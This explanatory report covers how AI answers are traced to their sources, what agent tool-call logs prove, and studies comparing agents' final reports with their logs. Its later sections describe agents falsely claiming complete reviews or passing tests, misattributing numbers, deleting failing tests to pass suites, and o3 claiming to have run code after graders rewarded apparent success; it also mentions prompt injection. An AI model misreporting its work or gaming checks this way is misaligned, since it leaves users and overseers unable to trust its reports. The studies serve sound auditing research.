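where P is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it originally wrote. A score near zero means that the source made little difference.

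Suppose the agent in the kettle example answers that shop A charges €6 for delivery and cites the shop's delivery page, which has a long table of charges by weight. It also retrieved a forum post that states the €6 figure outright, but didn't cite it. The invented results below use natural logarithms.

| Source removed | Probability of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Delivery page (cited) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
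| Forum post (not cited) | 0.30 | 1.10 |

A score of 1.10 means the answer became about a third as likely. The delivery page supports the answer, and the user can rely on it. But the forum post had far more influence. If it had given €8, the agent might well have repeated that figure and still cited the delivery page.

Testing every source separately takes one extra run of the model per source. That is manageable for three web pages, but a long report can take many runs, especially if the developer wants to score individual sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, reduces the number of runs. It removes a random selection of sentences, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's weight in the formula as its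 score. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure can set most weights to zero and needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

Scoring an answer with ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it. The runs, each with some of the sources removed, can be done in parallel, and one set serves every statement in the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces a later method that does most of the removals in advance. It uses them to learn how a model's attention weights, the numbers that control how much each word draws on earlier words, predict the effect of removing a source. This method is about as reliable as those that repeat the removals for each answer, and several times more efficient. These methods are mainly useful to developers, because users of a commercial assistant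 generally can't see the necessary probabilities or attention weights.

A low score can have several causes. The model may already know the fact, so even a page that fully supports the statement scores low. The statement may also follow from an earlier one. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the model can work out the age from the first sentence, so removing the page with the birth date barely affects the second. In a research agent, a page can also influence the answer by prompting the next search, and deleting the page from the final prompt wouldn't measure that influence.

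### Two sources with the same fact

Removal tests are least reliable when several sources contain the same information. Suppose shop A's kettle page also gives the delivery charge as €6. Removing the forum post now lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, and removing the kettle page lowers it only to 0.89, because the remaining source still gives the charge. Removing both lowers it to 0.30. Tested separately, the sources score 0.02 and 0.01, so neither appears to have influenced the answer, even though the answer depended heavily on having at least one of them.

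Repetition of this kind is common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. For about a fifth of the questions from one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere other than the place the benchmark listed. For questions about financial reports, the share was 54%. They then tested four models on questions with such copies, first covering the listed place and then covering every copy they had found. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94% of its correct answers when the listed place was covered and 53% when every known copy was covered. Across the four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct in the first test but not in the second. The percentages from these tests are each based on only 25 to 32 questions, selected because they had copies, so they don't apply to documents in general.

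ContextCite also has trouble with copies, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected, because a linear formula can't represent two sources that substitute for each other. Yuan and colleagues found that when a fact also appeared elsewhere, the listed passage received about a third of its usual score, while all the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally would.

One remedy is to divide the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a source's effect over every possible order of adding the sources. If we treat the forum post and the kettle page as the only two sources, they get 0.55 and 0.54, which add up to the full 1.10 apart from rounding. But the calculation requires the answer's probability for every combination of sources. Five sources have 32 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG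 with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. The paper's approximation assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic for documents retrieved to answer one question.

Another remedy is to find all the copies and cover them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model do this, and it closed 78% of the gap between covering one copy and covering all the copies they had marked. This tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but it doesn't show which copy the model read.

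### What the source list leaves out

The number of links under an answer may differ from the number of pages the assistant read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared links with search logs for about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, taken from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' replies to the same question. Perplexity's Sonar models had a median of ten pages in the log and five cited, although the paper's abstract puts the typical number cited at three to four. Google's Gemini models had a median of four pages in the log, but 92% of their answers had no clickable citation.

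Strauss and colleagues are mainly concerned about publishers who get no credit for their work, and they count every page in the log as relevant. An uncited page may have contributed nothing, or it may have been the forum post in the kettle example. A reader can't tell which from the list of links, and would need a removal test to tell from the log.

The logs in this study may also be incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-4o search models appeared to cite almost every page they visited, but 7% of their citations pointed to pages that weren't in the log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs to little more than the cited pages. The same doubt applies to their finding that 24% of GPT-4o answers and 34% of Gemini answers involved no web page, even with search switched on. Some of those answers probably came from training alone, while others may have used pages that the companies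 didn't disclose. The figures describe spring 2025, and all these products have changed since.

The list also leaves out pages the system never opened, perhaps because its search engine ranked them too low. If an assistant recommends a kettle after reading three reviews, the user can check those reviews but can't tell whether ten others disagreed. The choice of search system affects which sources get used. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, even though one company runs all three.

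Cited sources also change when a user asks the same question again. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) submitted 200 queries on each of three consumer topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. For each pair of answers to the same query, he measured the overlap in cited websites by dividing the number of sites that appeared in both answers by the number that appeared in either. For example, two lists of six sites with four in common have an overlap of 0.5.

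| Service | Median overlap | Pairs with identical sites | Pairs with no site in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.29–0.31 | 0.01–0.10% | 0.4–1.6% |
| SearchGPT | 0.33–0.40 | 5.3–8.0% | 6.1–8.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 3.3–4.7% | 1.1–2.4% |

The ranges cover the three topics. Overlap between individual pages would be lower, since two answers can cite different pages on the same site. Changes to the web probably explain little of the variation. Sielinski also repeated the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours. That is too short a time for most pages to change, but the mix of cited sites still shifted from one round to the next.

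These measures cover only the sources, so the answers may have agreed more than their citations did. If the answers agreed, no single site on the list was necessary for the conclusion. Otherwise, the first answer was only one of several the user might have received. A user with an important question can ask it several times and compare both the answers and the sources. Researchers similarly use repeated runs to investigate why an agent acted as it did.

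### When influence matters

For a single fact that the user can check, it is usually enough that the cited source supports the claim. If shop A's delivery page gives a charge of €6, a buyer has no reason to care whether the model got the figure from that page, a forum or its training. A post-rationalized citation is still useful here because it leads to a real page where the buyer can confirm the charge.

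Whether a source influenced the answer matters more when the answer is a judgement based on many sources. An assistant might favour a product because of what it learned in training, then find and cite a review that fully supports its recommendation. The user would think the recommendation was based on the review, but a bad review might not have changed it.

Developers need to know about influence for a different reason, which is to find the page that caused an error. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page to control the answer. No accurate citation would support the resulting statement, but the page with the instructions should have a high removal score. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

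Wallat and colleagues argue that influence is also important in law and medicine, where a reader may need expertise to judge whether a complex document supports an answer. A patient who can't assess a clinical paper might at least want to know that the model relied on it, although this is weak reassurance because the model could have misread the paper. Support and influence are more informative together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model was considerably better at recognising its own mistakes this way than when it was given all the documents.

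## Tool-call logs: what an entry records and what it proves

Citations cover what an agent read, but many agents also take actions such as editing files or placing orders. Users need the tool-call log to check those actions. An entry is strong evidence of what the agent requested, but often weak evidence of what happened as a result.

### From request to effect

Suppose the user in the kettle example asks the agent to buy the kettle from shop B. The model writes a request that names a tool, "place order", and its arguments: one kettle, €35 and the user's address. The harness checks that the agent may use this tool, perhaps asks the user to approve the purchase, and sends the order to the shop. The shop's server charges the card, creates the order and replies "Order 5512 accepted". The harness stores the reply and passes it to the model. The log entry might look like this:

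| Field | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Call 7 | Which result belongs to which request |
| Tool and arguments | Place order: one kettle, €35 | What the model requested |
| Start and end | 14:05:02 to 14:05:04 | When the harness ran the call |
| Status | Success | Whether the tool reported an error |
| Result | "Order 5512 accepted" | What the tool returned |

The fields vary between harnesses. For a terminal command, the status is usually an exit code, a number the command returns when it finishes, with 0 conventionally meaning no error. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) adds a result count and facts such as names and prices, which ordinary software extracts from the output. If an agent claims that a search returned five results but the entry records three, a program can detect the mismatch.

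The purchase involves three separate events: the model requested the order, the harness executed the call, and the shop created the order. The log records the first two directly because they happened inside the harness. The third happened on the shop's computers, so the log contains only the shop's reply. Either of the first two can happen without the next, since the user might refuse permission for the call, or the shop might receive the order but have no kettles left.

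*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call by its action *a*, its response *r*, and the state of the world before and after, *S* and *S′*. It calls a tool atomic if the response faithfully reflects the change from *S* to *S′*, so that every call visibly succeeds or visibly fails. A log records *a* and *r*. The reader can infer the call's effect from the response if the tool is atomic, but many real tools are not.

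The kettle order could go wrong in any of the four ways Mansoor and colleagues list. The shop's reply might get lost after it creates the order, so the log shows a timeout even though the user has bought a kettle. The order might exist but not yet appear in the user's account, so an agent that looks there concludes that the purchase failed. The shop might charge the card and return a success code but fail to book the delivery. Or another customer might buy the last kettle after the agent checks the stock, so the order fails even though it was reasonable when the agent placed it.

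A tool call can return an error message even though it took effect, and an agent that retries it may repeat the effect. Mansoor and colleagues simulated an office system with such faults and asked an agent to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that simply retried failed calls repeated an effect in 72% of runs. When software checked the state of the system before allowing a retry, the figure fell to 20%. The researchers had instructed the first agent not to check, and they chose the fault rates, so 72% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in practice. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying worked about as well as checking and then retrying, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check.

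A log can also miss an action entirely. If the harness writes an entry only after a call returns, and crashes before writing it, an order placed by that call exists but the log doesn't show it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) has Codex produce a record before and after each tool call, so an interrupted call would leave the first record without the second. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a stricter system for agents that handle money, which can hold back an action until it has stored the record of the decision to allow it.

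Even a complete record doesn't establish that the arguments were right. If a model misreads a loan request for 40,000 as one for 4,000, Janus applies all its checks to the 4,000. Arslan tested this with an automatic approver that accepted every application. Janus refused every loan whose declared amount exceeded the limit, but it paid some loans where the application's text didn't support the declared amount, four in one run and three in another.

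### Fifteen files and a test run

Coding tasks produce much longer logs than purchases do, and the agent's final report combines many claims. Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace the old support address in 15 files of a shop's website and run the tests. The log has six entries.

| Entry | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for the old address | 15 files listed |
| 2 | Edit the contact page | 1 replacement made |
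| 3 | Edit the returns page | 1 replacement made |
| 4 | Run the script "replace_rest" | Exit code 0, no output |
| 5 | Run the checkout tests | 42 passed, 118 not selected |
| 6 | Ask a sub-agent to check every link on the site | "All links work" |

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The final report contains five claims that the developer can compare with the log entries.

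| Claim in the final report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A search found the old address in 15 files." | Confirmed | Entry 1 lists them |
| "I updated all 15 files." | Undecided | Entries 2 and 3 cover two files, and entry 4 may or may not cover the other 13 |
| "All 42 checkout tests passed." | Confirmed | Entry 5 contains this result |
| "The test run covered the whole project." | Contradicted | Entry 5 left out 118 tests |
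| "A second agent checked every link." | Undecided | Entry 6 contains only the request and the reply |

A program could reach some of these verdicts without a language model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) assigns a type of evidence to each type of claim. The program checks a claim that the agent called a tool against the log, and a claim about a value in a file against the file itself. It can also check which arguments a call contained, or whether a required action is missing. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate "faithfulness checker".

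In the example, the contradiction comes from an entry in the log. Perhaps more often, the reader has to notice that an entry is missing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give several real cases from their coding sessions. In one, the agent reported "All tests pass" but had only searched through the test files, not run them. In another, it claimed to have uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no upload command. In a third, it announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) when it had only inspected existing records. The reader can safely conclude that such a claim is false only if the log is complete, because a script or sub-agent could have taken the action without a separate entry.

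Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also separate claims about actions from claims about outcomes. "I edited the contact page" can link to the call that made the edit. "The bug is fixed" describes the program's state, so it needs a link to a later action that verified the fix, such as a test. They suggest that interfaces should mark outcome claims that no logged action verifies.

If a checker could return only "true" or "false", its verdict on the 15 files would be a guess. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) avoids this with a third verdict for obligations that the evidence neither establishes nor contradicts. In 30 completed test runs, the agents met their obligations in 23 and violated them in two, and five remained unresolved. All five came from a task in which the agent needed a trusted answer to a question and didn't get one. A simpler check that looked only for the finished document counted these runs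 as failures, although an agent without an answer may be right not to act. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), tested on 1,392 historical records from agent evaluations, similarly gives no verdict, rather than a favourable one, when evidence is missing.

### What an entry can miss

A success message may describe an action that had no lasting effect. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* includes a sample bug in which a settings page displays "Saved" after the user clicks a button, but the setting reverts when the page reloads. If an agent clicked that button, the harness would correctly log the click and the "Saved" message. An agent that then reported the setting as saved would be wrong, even though its report matched the log.

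The same problem affects tools that only retrieve information. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looks for calls that appear successful but return incomplete or altered information without warning. In one illustration, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records". In the 15-file example, a search tool that stopped after 15 matches would produce the same entry 1, however many other files contained the old address.

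Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 biological databases that an agent reached through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' own software interfaces and 25 in the code connecting those interfaces to the agent. Missing data was the most common type. The agent generally reported obvious errors, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a list might be incomplete. The test cases came from a search for likely failures, so the count does not show how often failures occur in ordinary use. But most of the failures arose before the agent interpreted anything, and a user who compared the report with the log would have missed many of them.

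A log entry may also fail to show what a script did. Entry 4 records that a script ran without an error, but the same would have happened if the agent had started it in the wrong folder and it had found nothing to change. If the agent wrote the script during the run, the log may contain its text, and the developer can work out what it should have done. If the script already existed, the log may contain only its name. Software that summarises logs has the same difficulty. For example, LEDGER identifies the files that an agent used from the text of each command and its output, but entry 4 has no output and names no web pages.

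A passing test can also cover the wrong thing. The 42 checkout tests probably don't involve the support address, in which case they would have passed before the agent changed anything. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version when they asked Codex to add a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The function was to find a shortest route that visits given points in order. Codex's first version passed its tests. Codex then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run, but the log showed two, one that covered the route and one that covered the safeguard.

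Test results also go out of date. If the agent edited the checkout page after entry 5, the entry would still be accurate, but it would describe code that no longer exists. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) deals with this by attaching a hash to each claim. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it changes whenever the data changes. Assay computes it from the code that the test concerns and everything that code depends on. When any of this code changes, the hash no longer matches, and Assay marks the claim as stale.

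If the hash covered the whole project, any edit would make every claim stale, but if it covered only the tested part, Assay would miss changes in the code that part relies on. In trials on five public projects and Assay's own code, the narrower hash missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed a new check. Assay's method had developers recheck between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims, so it saved a lot of work in some projects and little in others.

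Assay also compares the number of tests with the number in earlier runs, because an agent can make a test suite pass by deleting the failing test. In scripted trials, Assay blocked all nine forms of cheating that Tiwari and colleagues had prepared. The trials didn't use a language model, so they don't show how well Assay would work against an agent that looked for new ways around it. Tiwari and colleagues also warn that fresh evidence may still be insufficient, for instance when a reviewer accepts a weak set of tests.

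Entry 6 has the last of these gaps. When an agent delegates work, its log may hold only the instruction and the answer, while the sub-agent's calls are in a separate log. The answer "All links work" is the sub-agent's final report, so the developer is again relying on an agent's account of its work and not on a record of its calls. The developer would have to open the second log to see whether the sub-agent visited 200 pages or two. This matters more now that products such as Codex run many agents in parallel.

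### Evidence from outside the log

The developer can settle the claim about the 15 files by looking at the files. A diff lists every line that changed, with its old and new text. Coding tools produce it by comparing two versions of a project, so it includes changes made by scripts and sub-agents as well as direct edits. Here, the diff should list 15 files with one changed line in each. A new search for the old address would be quicker and should find nothing.

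A diff shows only the net change, not who made each change, in what order, or whether the agent tested them. In the NetworkX session, the final diff shows the original function and the later safeguard as a single piece of code, and only the log shows that the safeguard came later. The diff also covers only the files being compared, so it would not include an email that the script sent.

A developer can check claims about how code behaves by running it again. If all 160 tests pass on the developer's own machine, that shows the code passes them now, but not that the agent ran them earlier.

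A failed re-execution doesn't prove that the report was false either. The developer's machine may have different software, the program may use random numbers, or the data may have changed. In one session that Kim and colleagues recorded, for example, Codex wrote a script to analyse air-quality data that failed because an optional piece of software wasn't installed. Codex changed the script and ran it successfully. Anyone who wants to repeat such an analysis needs the final script, the original data and a list of the software used.

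Re-execution is a poor check on actions that affect the outside world, since repeating the kettle order would buy a second kettle. It is safer to read the state of the system without changing it. For work on websites, the harness can save a screenshot or the text of the page after each step, which helps when the log is hard to interpret. GUI-Odyssey, a public collection of agent runs that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered using, stores each step as an action type and a screen position. A reader can't tell from "click" and two coordinates whether the agent chose the red kettle or the blue one, but a screenshot would show which. A saved page still contains only what the site displayed at that moment, so it would reproduce the misleading "Saved" message.

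The best evidence of an effect usually comes from the system the agent acted on. For the kettle, this is the order history in the user's account, and for the payment, it is the bank's record. An agent can make these checks itself. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests how agents handle requirements that users leave unstated, found that successful agents checked the result of a change as well as the setting. After turning on captions, for example, they opened a preview to see whether captions appeared. The log then includes the preview, which a reader can use to verify the outcome.

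Researchers can check more in a test environment because they know the correct result in advance. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), the evaluation software compares the final database with one that contains the correct changes, which catches unwanted changes as well as missing ones. Ordinary users have no such reference copy, but they can check narrower facts, such as whether money moved exactly once. Even then, they may have to wait, because some systems take time to display a change.

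### Linking claims to entries

All of these checks require the reader to find the relevant evidence, which is easy with six entries and tedious with several hundred. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a missing link between execution logs and the records attached to individual claims. An auditor needs the two joined together, because a log can be used to reconstruct the run but may not show which words of the answer a particular entry supports. A record attached to a claim can identify a passage in a source, but it may not show that the claim came from the run under review.

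Codex had a simple form of this link when OpenAI launched it in May 2025. The launch post includes the model's standing instructions, called the system message, which required Codex to add citations to its final response whenever it had browsed files or used terminal commands. A citation could give a file's location and line numbers, or the identifier of a piece of terminal output and the lines within it. In pull requests, Codex had to cite files in its summary of the changes and terminal output in its section on testing.

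In the 15-file example, the claim that all 42 checkout tests passed would carry a pointer to the line in entry 5. If Codex attached the same pointer to the claim about the whole project, the developer would open it and see that 118 tests had not run. The system message required correct line numbers and output "directly relevant" to the words before the citation, but OpenAI still considered it essential for users to review all the code manually.

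Later versions kept the evidence and added other ways to inspect it. When GPT-5-Codex was released, VentureBeat reported that each task still came with logs, test results and citations. *Inside the Codex App Workspace* (2026) describes a sidebar, added to the Codex app in April 2026, that displays the agent's plan, sources and generated files while it works. The *Codex Manual* directs users to a diff panel, where they can select a line and send comments to the agent. It also suggests asking Codex to run the smallest relevant set of tests and to "Report the commands and results", so the user knows what to look up in the log. OpenAI now advertises that Codex uses browser and computer tools to verify its work.

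LEDGER organises the log around claims. It runs alongside the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work. A conventional program copies and sorts the original records, which form the bottom layer. A language model then groups these records into units, such as a command with its output, and groups the units into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds labelled links between them. A link might indicate that a command produced a table, that a test checked a changed file, or that a result supports a claim in the final report. The reviewer starts at a claim and follows the links back to the original records.

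Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on two Codex sessions that used GPT-5.5. In the air-quality session, a reviewer could go from the reported daily pattern of pollution to the table and plot behind it, and from there to the failed script, the repair and the successful run. In the NetworkX session, a reviewer could follow the links from the claim of completion to the changed files, the tests and the earlier searches that explained why Codex had put the new function where it did. Kim and colleagues, who developed LEDGER, didn't measure how often the links are correct or whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than with the plain log.

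The links are also less reliable than the records they connect. The language model may group the wrong entries or link a claim to a test that doesn't cover it, and a reviewer who sees the link may be less inclined to check. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing and not a source of truth, and the interface keeps the original records one click away. They also propose replacing as many of the model's judgements as possible with direct measurements, such as a record of every file that a command reads or changes. Such a record would show what the script in entry 4 did to the other 13 files.

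## How well agents' final reports match their logs

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code for its users. The model had no tool for running code, so anyone who knew this could tell the claims were false without checking a log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed the graders in o3's training, which had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then tried to correct the behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

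Current agents usually have such tools, so a reader has to compare the agents' claims with the log. In 2026, several research groups did this for hundreds or thousands of runs.

### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents' final reports leave out, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions from developers working on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

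Their first measure is omission:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to) / (all logged actions)

Suppose an agent reads 12 files, makes 6 edits and runs 4 commands. It then reports, "I corrected the date format on the invoice page. The invoice tests pass." The report mentions one edit and one command out of 22 actions, so omission is 1 − 2/22, or 0.91.

This is close to the average of 0.906 for the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. High omission isn't a fault in itself, since few users want a list of every file the agent opened. The formula also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I made six edits" would count as mentioning only one of them.

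Omission hardly depended on how well the session had gone. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't treat a sparse report as a sign that the work went badly.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or executing. They scored the list against the log with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.20. Much of the low average is due to length, because a list of four actions can't score above 0.13 against a log of 59, even if all four are right.

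### When the agent abandons its plan

The other two measures compare the order of actions in the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R). Both use the longest common subsequence, or LCS, which is the largest number of steps that two lists share in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / (number of steps in P)

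If an agent plans to read the code, change it and run the tests, but its log contains only two reads and two edits, then two of the three planned steps appear in order. Divergence is therefore 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The average across 2,646 sessions was 0.36. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later corrected the agent's code. This makes sense because an agent often has good reason to change its plan when it learns something from the code.

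Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than the log:

repair = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / (number of steps in R)

If the agent in the example reports that it read the code, changed it and ran the tests, all three steps match the plan, but only two match the log because the agent never ran the tests. Repair is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. A negative value would mean that the report was closer to the log than to the plan.

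Across 2,327 sessions, the median was zero, and 39% had a positive value. Repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports follow the log when the agent keeps to its plan, but drift back towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

Part of the relationship between divergence and repair follows from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so repair cannot be positive when divergence is zero. The highest value repair can reach rises with divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three lists, but that doesn't remove this constraint. The constraint doesn't explain why some values are positive. A plausible explanation is that the model wrote some reports partly from the plan. But the measure compares only types of action,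 so it can't detect a report that names the wrong file for an edit.

### Claims to have read files

A claim is easier to disprove when it concerns a simple action that always leaves a trace, so Smyth and colleagues tested claims about reading. In their test, OverclaimBench, they give an agent a folder of files to review and ask it to explain what the review covered. The five scenarios are planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the task is feasible.

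To measure which files an agent read, a conventional program first finds the lines that occur in only one file. It counts a file as touched if at least one of that file's unique lines appears in a tool result, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or had a sub-agent read it. A file name alone is not enough. This standard is generous, because one unique line is enough for a file of any length.

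A language model then compares the agent's report with the list of touched and untouched files. If the agent missed any files, the model classifies the report by whether it claims a complete review, doesn't mention the gap, or admits it. Only a false claim of completeness counts as an overclaim, since the log contradicts it. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it makes that claim or doesn't mention the gap.

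The study covered 12 models, with 20 runs per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The agents touched every file in 366 of them, or 32.1%. Of the 774 incomplete runs, 409 ended with a false claim of a complete review, 213 with no mention of the gap and 152 with an admission. The first two groups, counted as misleading, made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows six of the models, each with 100 runs.

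| Model | Touched every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

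The ranking depends on how one treats reports that don't disclose an incomplete review. Opus 5 has the lowest share of misleading reports, but it made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs, compared with 10% for Grok-4.6, which usually didn't mention the gap. The prompt asked agents to explain the scope of their review, so leaving this out is hard to excuse, but a careful reader might at least notice that the report contains no claim of full coverage.

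OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after trying to correct o3's false claims through training, but the three models in this test still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. The training may have reduced false claims in other situations.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether sub-agents help. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to touch every file. But when they missed some, their reports were misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

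### What the unread files contained

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a problem that can be seen only by reading several files together. This let them check whether incomplete reviews missed anything important.

| Kind of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 42% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 58% |
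| Admitted the gap | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file, and agents that admitted a gap missed even more. The misses happened mainly because the agents hadn't read the relevant lines, not because of the false claim. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 2% of the others. A false claim still harms users, because it gives them no reason to check the files the agent didn't touch.

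In 18% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines, so opening every file doesn't guarantee a thorough review.

The percentages don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

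### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In ordinary work, agents' reports cover much more than which files they read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 435 work reports from SWE-chat, one per session, with the preceding records. It counts a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it asserts more than the records establish. This category is broader than overclaims, because a claim without enough evidence may still be true. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had more than one.

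To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. They couldn't classify 56 of these because the records didn't establish the state of the work at the relevant time. Code, images or information about the running program may have been missing. The agent's admission couldn't replace that evidence because it was also the agent's own account. The table shows the other 339 claims, some of which belong to more than one category.

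| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69%) | The agent reported "Done", but had pushed its changes to a different branch from the one in the pull request |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without ruling out others |
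| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | The agent reported that a fix was running properly, based on a health check of the previous version |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result. The test results were in the log, but a developer who checked only those could not have told whether the changes had reached the pull request. Settling disputes like these took users an average of 4.3 further messages.

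Another agent ran a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting. The agent filtered out all the output except the line that gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The line showed that the check had run, but the program can print the same line when it has found problems.

A third agent tried to repair a plugin that hung at startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real software, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung again on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that it had not checked startup in the real software. The agent would still get credit for its work, and the user would know what to check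 next.

These categories describe errors that users noticed and agents acknowledged. Subtler errors may follow a different pattern, so the 69% figure for overstated success may not apply to the 435 sampled reports.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Misattributed evidence often consists of numbers. In a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent scientific papers. A language model checked the 135 resulting papers for research integrity and passed only 21. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) ask whether the agents had invented their numbers or taken them from the wrong place.

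Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a sample of numbers from 18 submissions with the agents' own result files. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, 158 came from the right source and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

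One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but in the files that was the score of the baseline the method was supposed to improve on. Another reported a single run's result as the average of three. The six numbers without a source weren't necessarily made up either, since some came from earlier papers and the agent may have calculated others without saving them.

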